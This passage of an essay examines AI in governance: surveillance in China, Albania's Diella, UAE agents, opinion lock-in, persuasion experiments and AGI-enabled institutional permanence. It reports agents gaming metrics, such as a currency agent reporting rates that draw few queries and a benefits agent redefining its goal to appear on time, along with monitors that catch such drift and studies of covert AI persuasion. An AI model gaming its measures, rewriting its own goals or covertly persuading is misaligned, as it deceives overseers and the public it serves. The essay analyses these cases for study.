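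The purchases also helped the firms. Those that won a police contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other firms lost out.

The police use the technology to counteract unrest, which is negative feedback. In a second feedback loop, unrest leads to purchases that improve the technology, which makes the next correction stronger. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between order and growth, because repression and innovation supported each other in this industry. It does not settle the broader question, because software products are a narrow measure of a society's capacities and the count of protests leaves out people who have grievances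 but stay at home. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, and they accept that other features of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful firm, may outweigh the benefit.

### What rulers cannot learn from frightened people

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, expected AI to make autocrats' judgement worse. Autocrats have long struggled to find out what people think, because people who fear punishment hide it. AI meant to reveal public opinion without the risks of elections or open debate learns from data that fear and official doctrine have already distorted. *Spirals of Delusion* warns that it may reinforce autocrats' "own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Democracies also use biased software, as the American tax audits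 show, but there the people it harms can more easily protest or sue, although Robodebt suggests that getting a remedy can still take years.

Autocrats could make disastrous decisions before they had AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression reduces the immediate threat to him but makes the consequences of losing power worse for him. He therefore chooses loyal advisers over competent ones, and they are less able to prevent a disastrous decision. AI could make this problem worse by giving the loyal advisers more impressive figures to present.

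Research on censorship has since supported part of the argument. The political scientist Eddie Yang ran an experiment with censorship data from China. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before, because people had stopped writing the posts it could have learned from. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that adding much more censored data hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025) calls this an "authoritarian data problem".

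The Twitter result also points to a way round the problem, since a censor can learn from people who write more freely abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests that authoritarian governments might turn to international data. How much a government can learn therefore depends partly on how freely people can write in other countries. Carnegie adds that users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones, so the censors' data are always somewhat out of date.

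Even a ruler with good data has to decide when a prediction justifies action. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this the calibration dilemma. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising a protest. A program with a low threshold might identify 900 of them but also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, about 100,000 innocent people, who may then become opponents. A program with a high threshold might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 700 organisers, who remain free to act. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this dilemma makes China's government swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it. Wiener described the same kind of oscillation, known as hunting, in a ship's rudder.

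Democracies face the same dilemma, but their courts and newspapers can expose some of the errors. The dilemma also gets easier as prediction improves. If a program found 900 organisers and flagged only 100 other people, the ruler would face little trade-off, so the dilemma is more a limit on present systems than a permanent protection.

The Chinese findings about facial recognition and censorship are compatible because the two tasks need different information. A camera can identify a person who says nothing, but a program that looks for dissent needs examples of what dissenters write. Repression damages this written data much more than it damages camera data. A government may therefore become better at stopping protests but worse at understanding them. Beraja and colleagues mention research suggesting that news of local unrest helps China's central government find out what local officials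 are hiding. If so, local police who prevent a protest may also stop the central government from learning, for example, that a factory has not paid its workers.

During the Covid pandemic, China's government had detailed data on people's movements and infections, and it kept strict lockdowns in place through most of 2022. In late November, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down part of Ürümqi, crowds protested in several cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to match. Police used phone records and facial recognition to trace some protesters, but within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The protests were probably only one of the reasons, since the virus was already spreading faster than lockdowns could contain it and the economic cost was high.

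## Language models and software agents in government

In China, software helped the police to find protesters, but people chose and ended the lockdown policy. In 2025 and 2026, a few governments announced that software would make some decisions. The programs are language models, which write text in reply to requests, and AI agents built on them. So far, governments have given these programs much less power than the announcements suggested.

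### A minister without powers

Albania's "virtual minister", Diella, is the best-known example. It began in 2025 as an assistant that helped people get official documents on the state's website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister and promised that it would award every public tender without corruption. The Greek news site Reporter noted that the government had not explained how people would oversee it. The idea had some merit because, as MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* points out, standard procedures leave officials less room to favour their friends, and the European Union wants Albania to deal with corruption before it joins.

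A year later, Diella's part in tenders was still unclear. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), the head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the director of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, in an investigation into rigged tenders. Nothing suggests that anyone misused Diella itself, but the program can do little to prevent corruption if someone can bribe the officials who decide what it compares.

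In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court refused a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the reasons were largely procedural. The court found that the decrees laid down no general rule it could review, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over state powers. Two judges dissented, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

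The court nevertheless described Diella, to which Albania has given the title of minister, as a platform that holds no office and cannot act independently. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that the official or public body that has a power in law remains responsible for using it. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that public bodies must keep AI under human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

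Rama has also announced a second system for tenders, Gjoni. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, spoke of AI in procurement only as an aim for the following autumn.

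### Faster laws, and the question of stability

In April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates set a target of moving half of all federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. The government is also developing a "Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem", which is meant to connect laws with court rulings, public services and public sentiment, find gaps in the law and help officials fill them. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026) reports that the system is expected to speed up the regulatory cycle by up to 70 per cent, and that a minister said in November that humans would still make the decisions.

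If the system works, it will provide feedback of policies in Wiener's sense by comparing a law's effects with its aims and suggesting a better method. It will also reduce what Deutsch called lag, but some of the delay in lawmaking gives people time to object. If a law takes under four months instead of a year, its opponents have under four months to organise. Citizens elect half the members of the Federal National Council, which only advises on laws. Public sentiment would therefore enter the system as a measurement rather than a vote, and officials could weigh it as they like.

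Governments now mostly use language models to answer questions about services, summarise documents and draft text for officials to edit. Albania has begun a trial in its administration's legal departments, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In 2025 British officials used a program called Consult to sort about 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and people checked the results. Officials delegate only a small task to such a program, but it acts as the sensor in the feedback loop. If it merges an unusual objection into a common theme, the minister may never hear of it.

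Neither Albania nor the Emirates names stability as an aim. Rama told the United Nations in September that Diella was meant to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces formation of UAE's AI and data authority* (2026) quotes Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Emirates' prime minister, as wanting a government that "decides faster, delivers better and never stops improving".

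China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid services open to the public to produce content that undermines "social stability", but this limits what a program may write and does not set a goal for a program that governs. Morgan (2026) makes stability the purpose of a design for overseeing AI, but defines a stable system as one where an organisation can reconstruct how it reached a decision. The reconstruction includes the model version, the data and the rules in force, which would help anyone contesting a welfare debt.

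For the projects in Albania and the Emirates, the cybernetic warning is therefore mainly about side effects. A government that wants constant improvement could still keep its society from changing if people all learned from the same few programs, which in turn learned from them.

### How a shared adviser could narrow opinion

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a language model learns from what people write, people learn from its answers, and the next version of the model learns from what those people write. As in performative prediction, the model changes the data that its developers later use for training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the loop could entrench beliefs, including false ones, until new evidence hardly affects them.

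In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. In each period, they each take a measurement with some random error. The users report their beliefs and confidence to the AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Each user then treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes that user's earlier belief, and so counts the same evidence twice. The AI collects this exaggerated confidence and passes it on to the other users.

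Whether the error dies away depends on trust. Let *λ*<sub>1</sub> be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight that each user gives to the AI's, and *N* − 1 the number of users. Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone eventually reaches the truth if

(*N* − 1) *λ*<sub>1</sub> *λ*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1

and that the group locks in to a false value if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, it is enough for each side to give the other slightly more than a tenth of full weight.

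The next table applies their equations to 100 users. It expresses confidence as the number of measurements a user's belief seems to be based on.

| Period | User's own measurements | Confidence, both weights 0.05 | Confidence, both weights 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 20 | 27 | about 1,050,000 |

By period 20, the users and the AI have made only 2,020 measurements in total, but in the last column each user is about as confident as if there were 500 times as many. A new measurement is therefore weighed against the equivalent of about a million earlier ones. The loop will amplify the new measurement too, but the earlier ones will continue to outweigh it, so the first few periods largely determine what everyone believes from then on.

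The proof does not establish how far from the truth the group will end up. In this example the group would usually end up close, because even the first round averages out the errors of 100 people. The loss of the ability to learn is more serious, since these users would hardly notice if the true value later changed. The number of users may also matter less than the formula suggests. If the AI divided a single unit of trust equally among its users, so that *λ*<sub>1</sub> was 1/(*N* − 1), lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

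They then simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 100 people whose starting views came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that read all their statements and sent back a summary. The simulated people revised their views according to how much the instructions told them to trust it. On all four topics, opinion moved towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for instance, the group began divided, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was near 0.9.

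This result held across eight runs, but the simulation made agreement rather easy. The researchers set the level of trust themselves and introduced no new facts, and 100 copies of one program may agree more readily than 100 people.

### What the records of real users show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models through a separate website over about a year. They extracted more than 5 million concepts from the users' messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They measured diversity by picking random pairs of concepts and finding the smallest branch that contained both. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if the smallest branch containing a typical pair is the whole tree, 0.5 if that branch has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are the same.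 The main tests covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues also looked for a downward turn in the trend whenever the website switched to a version trained on newer human data. On their main measure, they found a significant one at all three switches they could test. Results on their other measures were broadly similar for two of the switches but mixed for the third.

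They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between individuals and the passage of time. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). With so many conversations, even a very small change can be statistically significant.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the hypothesis. Something else may have changed at about the same time as the models, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped. People's questions to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone who starts using it for tax forms has not necessarily lost interest in religion. A drop in diversity also falls far short of lock-in, which requires people to stop responding to evidence. People check facts elsewhere and models learn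 from sources other than their users, but nobody yet knows how much these influences weaken the feedback loop.

The loop would be tighter if citizens wrote their replies to a consultation with the same model that officials used to summarise them. Part of what the ministry took for public opinion would then be the model's own tendencies. Officials could guard against this by reading a random sample of the replies themselves and meeting some of the people affected.

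### Agents that return to equilibrium

Some researchers want to build regulation into groups of AI agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) describes an economy in which agents trade, make contracts and police one another. It is designed to return to its "constitutional equilibrium" after a deviation. The design is based on the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's idea that the parts of a society rich in information, such as its values, control the parts rich in energy, such as its economy. *Governance by Design* (2026) uses the same hierarchy as a principle for governing agents across the internet.

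Ruan gives the example of a bank's currency-conversion agent that gradually learns to report rates that cause few queries instead of correct ones. Using a charter's existing definition of a deviation, monitoring programs detect that the agent's results vary too little. They gather the records and restrict the agent's credentials. A human board and its software advisers find the gap in the rules and close it by setting a minimum level of variation for every agent. The agent then loses part of a deposit.

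Participants in Ruan's economy can vote on its operating rules, but no vote can override its charter of basic values. A human board at the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, guards the charter. Placing some values beyond a vote can protect minorities, as national constitutions do. But the people the agents affect may have no say in who sits on that board, and Ruan accepts that more work is needed on why everybody should consent to the system's decisions. The bank and its figures illustrate a design that nobody has yet put to this use.

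*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents share a limited resource and make their own rules. Any agent can propose a rule as a short program, such as one that limits each agent's catch to seven. The program first runs on a copy of the simulated world so that its proposer can see everything it would change, and then the agents vote. An adopted rule runs automatically until the agents amend or repeal it. Trial runs like this would also be useful to human governments. If Australian officials had tested Robodebt's formula on a few hundred past cases with complete payslips, they would have seen the false debts before sending any letters.

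Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply cybernetics to single agents on long tasks. An agent that writes software for hundreds of steps may stop pursuing what its user wanted and work only on passing the latest test. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose a fast loop that restates the original task every 20 to 50 steps, with a list of what the agent has finished and what is still broken. If the same requirement stays broken through several checks, a slow loop reformulates the goal or refers it to a human. In their view, a design that mixes the two loops' jobs will produce an agent that is too rigid or whose aims drift.

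Wang and colleagues take this arrangement from Ashby's ultrastability, but Ashby's homeostat changed only its connections, not the limits it had to stay within. The difference would matter in a public office. Suppose an agent has to decide every benefit claim within ten days and keeps failing. If it can reformulate its own goal, it might start counting a claim as decided once it has asked the applicant for another document. If only an official can change the goal, the agent has to report that it is missing the deadline.

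The slow loop also starts only when the agent fails, so a bad goal that the agent can easily meet, such as the controller's goal of keeping the number of nurses at exactly 100, would never trigger a review.

### Persuading people secretly and openly

Dubarle thought that a governing machine could stabilise society if most people were unaware enough for the skilled players to exploit them. In experiments relevant to this claim, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026).

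*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants in which a chatbot argued covertly against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. Even if the covert effect kept adding up at the same rate, it would take more than three years to match that one conversation.

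This is good evidence against the idea that a government could easily steer people without their knowledge, although a single point can decide a close election. The comparison is also not quite even, because the covert chatbot waited for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was presumably devoted to it. Some of the difference may come from the amount of argument rather than the secrecy.

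The larger effect did not depend on the public being unaware, so Dubarle's condition may be the wrong thing to watch for. A government trying to keep opinion steady through open persuasion would need to control who else could argue. If rival parties and campaign groups all had persuasive programs, some of the effects would probably cancel out, and voters might hear better arguments than they do now. If only the government's program were available, it could pull many people in the same direction even though they knew it was trying to. This concern is closer to Wiener's complaint about who controlled the press and radio.

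### Institutions that could outlast their founders

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do practically all the work people can, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. This is a claim about what would be possible, not about what is likely or desirable.

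Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with the reasons institutions have changed in the past. Leaders die, their successors want different things, subordinates disobey, and rivals invade. An institution run by AI could avoid most of this. Its officials would not age, and it could compare them with stored copies and restore any whose goals had drifted. It would still need protection from outsiders, so the three writers assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

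Storing the goals is the easiest part. If a charter takes up a million bits and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, about 43 per cent of the bits in a single copy would be wrong after a million years. If the institution instead kept five copies and corrected every bit each year to match the majority, the chance of any lasting error over the same period would be about 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which a war or a shared software fault could prevent.

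People can change how they apply a text even when its wording stays the same. The United States constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the ban allowed executing people for crimes committed at 16 or 17, then reversed itself in 2005. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested storing the interpreters too, in the extreme case as computer emulations of human brains, so that the institution could ask the original minds new questions. This would prevent much of the drift in interpretation. But a mind from the past may have no settled view on something it never imagined, and its answer could depend on how the question was worded.

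To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, an institution would also need a yearly risk of failure below about seven in ten million, and nobody could test that figure in advance. Developers cannot yet be sure that an AI system will keep a goal they give it. That makes deliberate lock-in harder, but a goal that nobody intended could still become entrenched.

Another reply is that any rigid order will eventually meet a problem that none of its responses fits. This argument worked quite well against Wiener's ant state, whose members could do only what they had always done. AI's recent discoveries in mathematics make the argument much weaker. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside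 mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao thought brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

These results show that AI can do more than return an average of what people already think, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the lock-in hypothesis. They are weaker evidence about goals, because mathematicians had posed the questions long before and what counted as a proof did not change. An institution with AI of this kind could invent new methods while keeping its purposes completely fixed. That inventiveness would help it last, because it could find new responses to new threats, including attempts to change it.

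### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A lasting institution of this kind would need powerful groups to agree on its purposes. In 2026 the American government could not agree even with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, on how the Pentagon could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

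In August a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

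Both sides had a reasonable argument about who should control the set point. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier, so officials had grounds to object when a private company tried to limit what the armed forces could do. But citizens may not know they are under mass surveillance, so they can hardly vote against it, and Anthropic's terms would have ruled that use out. However, those terms would have covered only Anthropic's models, and the company could have changed its mind. Congress could instead write the limits into a law that would bind every supplier and that a later Congress could openly revise.
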